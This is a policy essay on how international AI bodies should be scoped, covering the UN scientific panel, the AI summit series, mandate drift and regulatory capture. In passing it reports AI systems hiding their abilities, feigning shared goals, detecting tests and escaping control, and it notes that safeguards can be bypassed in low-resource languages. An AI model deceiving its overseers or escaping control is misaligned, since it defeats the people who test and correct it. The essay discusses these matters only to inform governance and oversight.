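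In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University described how large the panel's task would be before it began work. A database of AI risks run by MIT researchers already had 1,600 entries. She expected the panel to start with global risks that matched the UN's existing work, including human rights, development, humanitarian aid, and peace and security.

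The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) set out eight main findings. One is about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Loss of control is the first of nine points under that finding, and the others include cyberattacks, faster science and payment standards for agents. In the more detailed half of the report, one of the seven chapters covers both security and the environment. Two of that chapter's six key points are about whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend and stay under control.

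The panel's conclusions on control are brief but alarming. It found that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act. Current oversight methods don't reliably catch a system that hides its abilities or pretends to share its developers' goals, and some systems can tell when they are being tested. The panel noted that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which could speed up progress and make future systems harder to control. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

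Mass-casualty risk gets much less space. The main passage is one item in a list of seven gaps in the evidence. There, the panel says that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use a bioengineered agent, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Elsewhere the subject appears only in passing, such as in one sentence of a discussion of cyberattacks. Because its mandate is civilian, the panel could study a terrorist group's use of AI to make a pathogen, but not a state's weapons programme.

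A narrow panel of the same size would surely have written more about both risks. It could have compared developers' safeguards against biological misuse, or examined how an escaped agent might copy itself and pay for computing power. The UN panel instead used much of its space for schools, farming, jobs, elections, child safety and languages that AI handles badly. This fits the argument that fewer tasks mean better work on catastrophe, but space is a poor measure of quality, and something other than the panel's breadth could also explain why it wrote less about these risks.

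One alternative explanation is haste. The 40 members took office in February and wrote the report in about six weeks, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch briefing. Another is the need for agreement. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Catastrophic risks are among the most contested, so a narrow panel that worked by consensus might also have been cautious about them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, which should be a better test.

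The panel's next steps suggest that a broad body can concentrate on catastrophe. Its July report listed possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control. Yet the panel made loss of control the subject of its first brief, published in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the Hugging Face incident and found three conditions for loss of control present together: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

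The brief shows that a broad mandate can be flexible. It also partly supports the third premise of the focus argument, because the panel changed its plans after a highly visible event. The panel may take longer to address a pathogen risk that has not yet produced a visible incident.

### Effects and laboratories

Other critics think the UN focuses on the wrong stage of AI. Accascina argues that the UN treats AI as a finished product made elsewhere, which governments can direct towards good uses and constrain with ethical rules. He calls this the demand side. The UN has no meaningful presence on the supply side, where companies train, test and release frontier models.

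This is a fair description of the UN's powers but a less fair one of the panel's report, which discussed the supply side at some length. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, though the panel can't enter a laboratory and check.

The gap Accascina describes is therefore mainly a missing function. He proposes a small UN unit to evaluate models, which would build on the UN's existing computing centre and ask companies to extend the voluntary agreements they already have with the British and American governments. A UN body could do that work without giving up its interest in jobs or education.

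Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) criticizes the panel's scope more directly. The column, written in April before the panel had published anything, argued that the broad mandate missed the distinct dangers of artificial general intelligence. It said the panel should make these dangers its main focus and start a working group under Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs. The report and the September brief show that the panel has considered systems that escape human control. But it has not made them its main focus, and probably couldn't with seven broad areas to cover.

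### Tests and incident reports

The best objection to the focus argument is that the two kinds of work often use the same tools. Whether it is testing for racial bias or for the ability to help with a bioweapon, a testing team needs access to models, computing power, and people who know how to elicit a model's capabilities. A hospital reporting a harmful error and a company reporting an escaped agent can likewise use the same secure system, and investigators can use similar methods to find the cause.

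Minor incidents can also be warnings of major ones. For example, a filter that fails to stop hate speech may also let through weapon instructions. The panel's members point to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage serious risks partly through incident reports and independent scrutiny. If airlines reported only crashes, investigators couldn't use near misses to learn how crashes happen.

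A broad body may even find dangers that a narrow one would miss. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A body that worked on access for speakers of those languages would have a good reason to test models in them. It might discover that a request for weapon instructions fails in English but succeeds in a language such as Tigrinya. A narrow body with mostly English-speaking staff would think the safeguard worked.

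These examples make it unlikely that the tasks compete as fully as the first row of the table describes. But shared skills don't determine whose priorities come first. Suppose a developer gives an international body two weeks with a new model before release, and the body's 20 testers can run only one thorough study. Some member states want to know whether the model discriminates against job applicants. Others want to know whether it behaves worse when its inputs suggest that no one is watching. The testers could do either study, so their skills don't help the director choose. If the first group of states is larger, or pays more of the budget, its question may come first every time. The AI summits moved away from their early focus on safety, even though safety experts were still available to advise them.

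Incident reporting involves the same choice at a later stage. A broad body could receive 50,000 reports a year, most of them about fraud, offensive content and wrong answers. The few that pointed towards loss of control would help only if staff recognised them and had time to follow them up. A narrow body would receive fewer warnings, but its staff would read each one for signs of catastrophic risk.

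Whether a broad mandate helps or harms work on catastrophe therefore depends largely on what is scarce. When a body is new and lacks equipment, data and access to companies, combining the two kinds of work can help it get resources that neither could obtain alone. Once it has them, the two compete for the limited time of its testers and leaders. This is a reason to guarantee time for work on catastrophe, which founders can do with a narrow mandate or a ring-fenced unit in a broad body.

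## Mandate drift: whether a narrow mandate stays narrow

A narrow mandate protects work on catastrophic risk only while it stays narrow. Mandate drift is a change in what a body works on, whether or not its founding text changes. A body can drift by taking on new issues, adding functions within the same issue, or neglecting its original work. People who worry about drift mostly fear neglect, but a body can add tasks without neglecting the old ones.

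Drift has several causes. Member states may add a task to an existing body because founding another would take years. Staff may look for new work to protect their jobs and budgets. For example, the leaders of March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects in 1958, once a vaccine was defeating the disease. Where countries take turns as host, each may change the agenda to suit itself. An event such as a terrorist attack may also force a body into unplanned work.

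A body that dealt only with catastrophic risk from AI could drift beyond its mandate. If its testers became good at finding hidden behaviour in models, health ministries would soon ask them to examine hospital software. The staff might welcome the extra money, and members might see no harm in the extra work.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summit series that began in 2023 is the obvious case to study, because it started with frontier risk and moved away from it. It has no treaty or permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) points out that a mandate can be implicit in what participating countries agree to, and the summits have had only this kind of mandate.

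| Summit | Date | Who backed the main government texts | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | No country represented there |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | China, on the ministers' text |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and Britain |
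| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | None of the leading AI powers |
| Geneva AI Summit | June 2027 (planned) | | |

Britain called the Bletchley meeting to discuss the safe development of frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments including China's and America's warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, intentional or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called bias, privacy and fairness critically important and encouraged help for developing countries. Despite this broad range of subjects, the agenda they set for themselves was fairly narrow and focused on frontier risk.

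Governments made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again. Nobody had to stop or delay anything. A smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

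At the Seoul summit, organised by Britain and South Korea, leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. They wanted AI to help close digital divides and advance the UN's development goals. But the summit also produced the series' most specific promises on catastrophic risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, as the consultancy Access Partnership noted.

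The UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep those risks below their thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate. The promise was voluntary, but no government had made a comparable one at Bletchley.

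France organised the Paris summit around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, made no new commitments on loss of control or mass-casualty risk and omitted the thresholds that ministers had promised to develop. The summit's most concrete results were in other areas, including a foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million in initial funding.

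The two governments that refused to sign had nearly opposite complaints. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security.

India gave the New Delhi summit the motto "People, Planet, Progress" and seven areas of work, one of which was safe and trusted AI. The United States, China and Britain endorsed the closing declaration, which was voluntary and set no limits on dangerous models. AI companies separately committed to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to improve model testing in more languages. Multilingual testing can also expose weak safeguards, but the companies presented it mainly as a way to make AI useful to more people.

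Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva summit. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants the summit to produce a joint declaration that the next host can develop further. He also wants to keep regulation to a minimum and let companies set many of the rules themselves, Blick reported in *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

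Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament want a narrower focus for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and have asked the government to put global AI risks at its centre, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Their motions would have Switzerland seek minimum standards for extreme risks from the most capable models and support an international network for independent evaluation and verification. The government is willing to accept the motions, but the National Council, the lower house, must still vote on them, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The government rejected a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the motion's aims, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The summit's agenda could therefore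 still change.

### What happened to the institutes and the scientific report

Most of the technical bodies that came out of the summits did not broaden their agendas, though the summits themselves did. Several lost the word "safety" from their names but kept much of their work on catastrophic risk.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to conduct safety tests and research within government, as a minister told the UK Parliament. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Dropping bias moved the institute closer to a narrow mandate, but ministers also gave it work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are not mass-casualty risks. The institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July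 2025 it announced a £15 million project on alignment, which is research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The American institute changed in a different way, keeping part of a narrow mandate, losing the emphasis on another part, and gaining commercial tasks that have little to do with catastrophe. The Biden administration set it up within the Commerce Department, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the announcement of the change did not list loss of control among the risks. The administration also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

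In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation on AI safety science. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower function, since measurement excludes much of what a safety institute might do, such as advising on policy. But it doesn't limit the issues members could measure, which might range from whether a model helps with bioweapons to how well it translates Swahili.

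The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has the clearest record, because each edition shows what its writers chose to cover. The writers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published an interim version in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) calls the interim report's scope intentionally narrow, because it covered only advanced, general-purpose AI and only the risks. It excluded recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. Ireland's representative on the report's advisory panel complained that the tone was too negative.

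Those limits concerned AI systems and the balance between risks and benefits, and did not confine the report to catastrophe. The interim version also covered bias, jobs, privacy and the environment. The first full edition, published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, covered mostly the same topics. The second edition, published in February 2026, was narrower. It focused on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the environment. It still covered jobs and added a section on human autonomy, so the report remains broader than a narrow mandate would be.

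Between 2024 and 2026, the leaders' meetings widened, while the scientific report and, for the most part, the British institute narrowed. A likely reason the report narrowed is that the UN was setting up its own panel with a broad mandate, which left less need for a second broad assessment. The British institute had permanent staff and money from a government that still cared about security risks, so its work didn't depend on what the next summit's host wanted to discuss.

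### Two older bodies that took on new tasks

The members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) kept adding issues to its mandate. The G7 founded it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits through banks. It writes standards for countries to put into law, reviews how well they do so, and publicly lists those that fall short. In 1996, its members extended the standards to the proceeds of other serious crimes. In October 2001, seven weeks after the 11 September attacks, they added terrorist financing. They later added the financing of weapons of mass destruction and wrote it into the main standards in 2012.

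The new tasks suited FATF's existing tools. If a bank must identify its customers and report suspicious transfers, its reports can help police find a terrorist's backers as well as a drug gang's profits. But the fit is imperfect, because a launderer tries to hide the origin of a large sum, while a terrorist may need only a small sum that someone earned legally. The official American inquiry into the September 11 attacks estimated that the whole plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, which the plotters moved in ordinary-looking transactions. Banks that looked only for large, unexplained sums could easily have missed them.

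It is hard to say whether the added tasks weakened FATF's work on drug money. FATF's own 2022 review found that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, compared with 36% in 2012, but these figures don't measure results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. There is no comparable estimate from before 2001, when FATF had fewer tasks, so its work may have been no more effective then. FATF never abandoned its work on money laundering and still reviews countries' controls on it.

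The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed with one issue but gained a new function. Since 1997, it has checked that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make more. After deadly gas attacks in Syria, its fact-finding team could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible, until Russia blocked its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation itself the task of identifying who carried out chemical attacks. The new team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017.

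Attribution did not stop the OPCW's original work. In July 2023, the United States finished destroying the last chemical weapons that any member had declared, and OPCW inspectors verified it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because states had already destroyed more than 96% of the declared stockpile before the vote on attribution, and the Americans were following a schedule that had little to do with Syria. Attribution also divided the OPCW's members. They had usually decided matters by consensus, but in November 2018 they had to vote on the budget, which passed by 99 to 27.

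An AI body could face the same difficulty even if it kept to a narrow range of issues and never looked at bias or jobs. Suppose it investigated escaped AI agents, and some agents then shut down a country's electricity grid. Members would want to know whether the developer had been careless or a government had directed the attack. If the body blamed a state, that state might stop sharing incident reports, which the body would need to prevent the next escape.

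A third example suggests that a treaty with a clear scope can still be expanded later. Velasco and colleagues credit part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, to its clearly defined scope. Yet in 2016 its parties added hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do very little damage to ozone. Manufacturers had adopted these chemicals as substitutes for the banned ones, so the treaty already covered the relevant industry. The ozone layer has continued to recover.

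In each of these cases, states formally decided to add to the mandate, and the original duties remained in force. The summits had no formal duties, so a host could leave out the previous year's subject without asking anyone to repeal it. However, the older bodies all survived, and a fair study of drift would also include organisations that lost their purpose and declined, which are harder to find and less often studied.

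### Why the summits changed

At most, broadening the summit agenda made it easier for a host with other priorities to neglect catastrophic risk. The simplest explanation is that adding jobs, culture and development left little time for it. That fits the Paris agenda but not Seoul's, which was broader than Bletchley's and came with stronger commitments on catastrophic risk.

The change of government in Washington, another popular explanation, came too late to explain the Paris summit's broader agenda. Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, but the British announcement of the companies' commitments had already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May, and Pouget and colleagues used the same name in August. Trump returned to office three weeks before the summit, and his administration's hostility to AI regulation explains the American refusal to sign much better than the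 summit's breadth does. It also explains why the American institute changed. His victory may have made negotiators more cautious about safety in the final text, though this is hard to establish from the public record.

The change of host fits the timing better. Britain organised Bletchley and helped organise Seoul, so Paris was the first summit without a British host. Pouget and colleagues had named France among the countries that may worry more about missing AI's economic benefits than about its risks. India then chose an agenda that suited a large developing country, and Switzerland has chosen one that suits a small country hoping to attract AI companies. The dispute in the Swiss parliament shows the host's power. Legislators who want an international meeting to deal with extreme risks are lobbying their own government because it can decide the agenda.

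Hosts can also change their minds. France broadened the series in 2025, but by November 2026, after a year of serious incidents, it was leading a much narrower effort, the "Paris Call for AI Security". President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

The lack of a secretariat probably made each host's choice matter more. Ministers at Seoul promised to develop thresholds, but no permanent office had the job of reminding them, preparing a draft or putting the subject on the Paris agenda. Velasco and colleagues recommended a small permanent team partly for this reason. They also saw a drawback in restricting hosts, because the freedom to shape a summit gives a president or prime minister a reason to invest in it. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit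 In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Switzerland says it wants to create "stable and effective processes" for the series. It is preparing the Geneva summit with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028.

A secretariat would not necessarily keep the agenda narrow. FATF has one, and its members have repeatedly widened its mandate. But a secretariat can keep old tasks going while members add new ones. If the summits had had a secretariat, participants in Paris might still have discussed culture and jobs, but governments might also have had to say publicly what had happened to their thresholds.

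The growing number of participants may also be a cause, though it is hard to separate from the change of host. The Bletchley declaration had the backing of 28 countries and the EU, while New Delhi's had 88 endorsements, many from governments whose main concern is access to AI. Access also came up at the Barbados summit of November 2026, which was not part of the series. Its official title was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, but participants also discussed testing models in local languages and sharing computing power within regions, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A host that invites poorer countries can't easily refuse to discuss what they came for, whatever title it gives the summit.

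Four summits are too few to separate these causes, especially since the host, the participants and the American government all changed between Seoul and Paris. The series does show that catastrophic risk can lose its place on leaders' agendas within nine months, even after governments and companies have made specific promises about it. It is much weaker evidence of how a treaty organisation would behave, because no founding text required the hosts to keep to the subject. If Switzerland adopts the motions and secures standards for extreme risks at Geneva, that would be evidence that a host can bring catastrophic risk back to the centre of the series without a secretariat or a written mandate.

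## Capture: who could bend the body to their interests

Capture occurs when companies or states bend a body's decisions to suit themselves, which can happen even if its mandate never changes. A captured AI body might keep testing models and publishing reports but use tests that the main developers could always pass.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They accept that other groups, such as labour unions, can do the same. In an international body, states can too. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute; show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and show that the industry intended the move and caused an appreciable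 part of it.

Suppose an AI body requires 30 days of independent testing before a release. If a developer shows that the testers finish all their useful work in 20 days and the body shortens the period, the developer has influenced the body, but the public has lost nothing. If the testers and the developer separately conclude that a model is safe, they simply agree. But the body has been captured if it cuts the period to five days over its testers' objections because the developer threatens to stop sharing its models, and then gives in on the next three rules as well.

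Reiss (2012) argues that close relations between an industry and its regulator can serve the public, partly because companies can warn regulators about unintended consequences. Tai (2016) wants scholars to study industry influence and social harm separately, since the word "capture" conflates the two. Both points matter for AI, because a body that refused to listen to developers would understand little about their models.

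Regulators can also come to think like the industry, which Engstrom (2013) describes as "cognitive" or "cultural" capture. Testers who spent years at AI companies might sincerely believe that a two-month delay is unreasonable, because in their old jobs it would have meant losing to a rival. This kind of capture is harder to detect because there may be no threat or favour for an investigator to find.

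Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it could. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if governments abolished or replaced the regulation. A body that found ten dangerous flaws a year and hid two to please a developer would be weakly captured, and abolishing it would mean losing its reports of the other eight. The capture would be strong if governments stopped testing models themselves because they trusted the body's worthless certificates. Carpenter and Moss's book examines several agencies, mostly American, and finds that capture was far from complete in each.

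Some well-known allegations of capture look weaker on inspection. Some critics said the Minerals Management Service was lenient before the Deepwater Horizon spill because oil companies' fees paid part of its budget. But *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) points out that the fees came from leases that were not producing oil or gas. The agency would have collected more by refusing companies permission to produce, so the fees gave it a reason to be strict.

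### The possible captors

The few companies that build frontier models are the most likely to capture a narrow AI body. They would gain from lenient tests, and they control the models, the data and many of the experts. The states that host these companies, above all the United States and China, are also likely captors. A host government may want to keep its companies ahead or to keep inspectors away from models that its armed forces use. The Trump administration has already told the American testing institute to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

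A broad body would face pressure from the same companies and states, and from others. If it ran a fund to buy computing power for poorer countries, chip makers would lobby it to buy their chips. If it wrote rules on harmful content, a bloc of authoritarian governments might press it to treat criticism of officials as harmful. Either group could distort part of the body's work without affecting its work on catastrophe, though the damage to its reputation might extend to that work too.

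Bayer favours a narrow mandate but still sees capture as one of the main dangers to the organisation she proposes. She fears that powerful states will dominate it, that leading AI companies will entrench themselves, and that smaller countries and civil society will have no real say. Her remedies include publishing decisions and audit results, rotating seats, and letting interested parties comment and appeal. Under her proposal, states could veto basic standards but not technical enforcement, and companies could help regulate access to models but not decide alone what counts as a risk. She evidently doesn't expect a narrow scope to protect the organisation by itself.

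### The case for a narrow body

The argument that a narrow body is harder to capture rests on three premises:

1. When a body has one measurable purpose, outsiders can easily see it depart from that purpose.
2. A body that deals only with catastrophe has no duty to promote AI, and so no official reason to go easy on developers.
3. A body with few issues gives its members few favours to trade.

The first premise is doubtful for catastrophic risk, because nobody can count the disasters a body prevents. A captured body could run fifty easy tests a year and look successful. A clear purpose does seem to help staff. Carrigan and Poole report that employees of American regulators that have non-regulatory missions as well tend to be less sure how their jobs relate to the agency's goals. But the study behind this finding measured agency performance, and an agency can perform badly without being captured.

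The third premise is plausible. Suppose one country wants a body to drop an investigation of its leading developer, and another wants money for an AI training centre. In a broad body, each could vote for what the other wants. In a narrow body, the first country would have to offer something outside the body's work, such as a trade concession. Diplomats arrange such deals, so a narrow scope makes this kind of bargain harder but not impossible.

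The second premise has the best historical test, because the United States once took the job of promoting a dangerous technology away from the agency that regulated it.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) produced nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics widely saw a conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the AEC, whose successors began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over safety regulation. Weapons and the promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

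After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The Kemeny Commission's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the new regulator, the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, one NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

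The investigators found that companies applying for a licence had to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant before anyone had solved the problem. The damaged reactor had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident, with some safety issues unresolved. Inspectors often failed to make independent evaluations, and the agency made little use of its limited power to impose fines.

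Removing the duty to promote nuclear power did not end the promotional attitude, at least within four years. The Kemeny Commission found that attitude among key officials below the top, and recommended an administrator from outside the agency who could bring in new people. But some of the failures it described can be explained without capture. The agency's commissioners were unsure of their roles, and the inspectors' manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do.

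Accounts of what happened next conflict. In a review ten years after the accident, the NRC said that it and the industry had made substantial changes. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the agency of giving in to the industry for nearly twenty years and letting serious safety problems fester. The NRC was judging itself, and POGO campaigns against this kind of failing. The United States also had no second nuclear regulator that kept both duties, so nobody can say how much worse an undivided AEC would have been. The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the evidence that it made regulation stricter is thin.

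For AI, the conflict arises only if a broad mandate includes promotion. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation has this problem because its tasks include bringing AI into industry. In the nuclear field, the IAEA combines promotion with inspection. But a body that covered every harm from AI and had no duty to spread the technology would avoid the conflict just as well as a narrow one. A narrow body that recruited most of its staff from AI companies might also take on their attitudes, as the NRC seems to have kept the AEC's.

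### One lobby or several

After the split, the NRC still regulated a single industry, which some legal scholars think makes capture more likely. Jonathan Macey argued in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992) that an interest group can more easily dominate an agency that regulates only one industry. A wider remit brings in groups whose interests conflict. Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) likewise treats capture as a problem of lopsided political pressure, and identifies five features of agency design that can help even it out.

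Suppose that five frontier developers would each gain $20 million from a rule that let them skip an independent test of whether their models can escape containment. The added risk would cost the public $200 million, or one dollar for each of 200 million people, so nobody would pay to travel to the hearing. Each developer, however, could spend almost $20 million on lobbying and still come out ahead. A body that heard only from the developers might well adopt the rule, even though it would cost the public twice what the developers would gain.

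Now suppose that the body has a wider remit and gives three other groups standing, meaning a formal right to take part. Unions would lose $25 million from the lax rule, civil-rights groups $15 million, and downstream firms, which build products on the developers' models, $40 million. If each group lobbies in proportion to what it could gain or lose, the balance changes as follows:

| Situation | Stake in the lax rule ($ million) | Stake against it ($ million) | Lead for the lax rule ($ million) |
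|---|---|---|---|
| The developers lobby alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The three other groups all oppose them | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Downstream firms side with the developers | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| The developers make a deal with the unions | 90 | 55 | 35 |

Opposition from the three groups cuts the developers' lead by four-fifths. But if downstream firms want new models quickly and gain $40 million from the lax rule, the lead returns to $100 million. In the last row, the developers offer the unions a retraining scheme that costs the developers $10 million and is worth $30 million to the unions. The unions then gain $5 million overall and drop their objection. The developers can offer this deal because the broad body also deals with jobs. Supporters of narrow mandates fear this kind of trading of favours.

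So a wider remit protects a body from capture only if the groups it brings in oppose the developers, keep opposing them, and care about the particular rule at issue. A union that joined to influence the body's work on jobs might send nobody to a hearing on containment. Founders can also give outside groups standing without widening the mandate, as in Bayer's catastrophe-only organisation, which would have seats for civil society.

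Macey's side has some historical support. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley told the US Senate that it became much harder to argue that industries acquired federal regulation for their own benefit after Congress passed environmental and workplace-safety laws in the 1970s that applied across the economy. But agencies with wide remits have faced the same accusation. In a 1987 study, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South, and concluded that large firms were using the rules against competitors. Carpenter and Moss, who describe the study, think this conclusion reads far too much into a statistical pattern.

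Good tests of how an agency's design affects capture are rare. In *Designing Agency Independence*, a review that covers Barkow's article, Metzger (2011) saw the 2010 American financial reforms as an unusual chance to see how "theoretical intuitions about agency structure" worked in practice. Macey's argument explains why a narrow body might face one-sided lobbying but doesn't establish how often a wider remit prevents capture.

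Capture also depends on public attention, which changes over time. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency once politicians can no longer win votes by defending the wider public, but a captured agency can recover if the public starts to care again. This is a problem for a catastrophe-only body because voters may follow its work closely after an incident like the one at Hugging Face and forget about it two years later, while developers send lobbyists every month. Recovery may also be slow. Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010) argues that politicians need good information and political will to free a captured agency. In an international body that works by consensus, the state behind the capture could block the reform.

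### Splitting the inspectors

Another defence is to divide the inspection of a company between regulators. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies this defence in a model where self-interested regulators may hide what they find in return for favours from the firm.

Suppose, to take a much simpler case than their model, that a new AI system has two flaws, one that helps people make pathogens and one that helps the system escape containment. Hiding one flaw is worth $3 million to the developer, because the body would then order a shorter delay. Hiding both is worth $10 million, because the developer could release on time. An inspector who knows about both flaws could demand up to $10 million for silence, so honest reporting would have to be worth at least that much to the inspector.

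Now suppose two inspectors each find one flaw, and neither knows what the other has found or will report. The first inspector's silence is worth $7 million to the developer if the second also keeps quiet, but only $3 million if the second reports. An inspector who wants to be sure the developer will accept can ask for at most $3 million, so keeping both inspectors honest costs $6 million, not $10 million.

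Laffont and Martimort's result depends on similar conditions. Each regulator must hold only part of the information and make offers that the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. In the example, an inspector willing to risk refusal might ask for $7 million. The saving would also disappear if the two inspectors shared their findings and bargained together, or if hiding each flaw were worth $5 million regardless of the other. Secrecy between inspectors also reduces safety, because a model that can both escape and design a pathogen is more dangerous than either inspector would conclude from their own findings.

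Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999) models a firm that knows more than its regulators. In the model, splitting regulation between two regulators reduced the firm's profit from this advantage, but also reduced economic efficiency.

None of this directly favours a narrow mandate. Two specialised bodies could examine the same developer, but so could two separate inspectorates inside a broad body. A single narrow body with one team of inspectors would lack that protection.

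### Depending on the developers

The premise that testers depend on the companies they test has the most direct evidence from AI of any in this debate. The UN's scientific panel found this dependence in its first report, and the British and American institutes test models only under voluntary agreements. If they publish an embarrassing result, the developer could give them less time with its next model.

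A legal right to inspect would help, but the Kemeny Commission's findings suggest that it wouldn't be enough. The NRC could inspect nuclear plants but still relied heavily on the industry's own records because it often lacked first-hand information. An AI body would need its own computing power and enough skilled testers to check what developers told it.

Those testers would be hard to find outside the industry, so the body might have to hire them from frontier developers, and some would expect to go back. Carpenter and Moss treat such movement between regulators and industry as a reason to suspect capture, not as proof of it. Requiring testers to wait two years before joining a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but might discourage good candidates.

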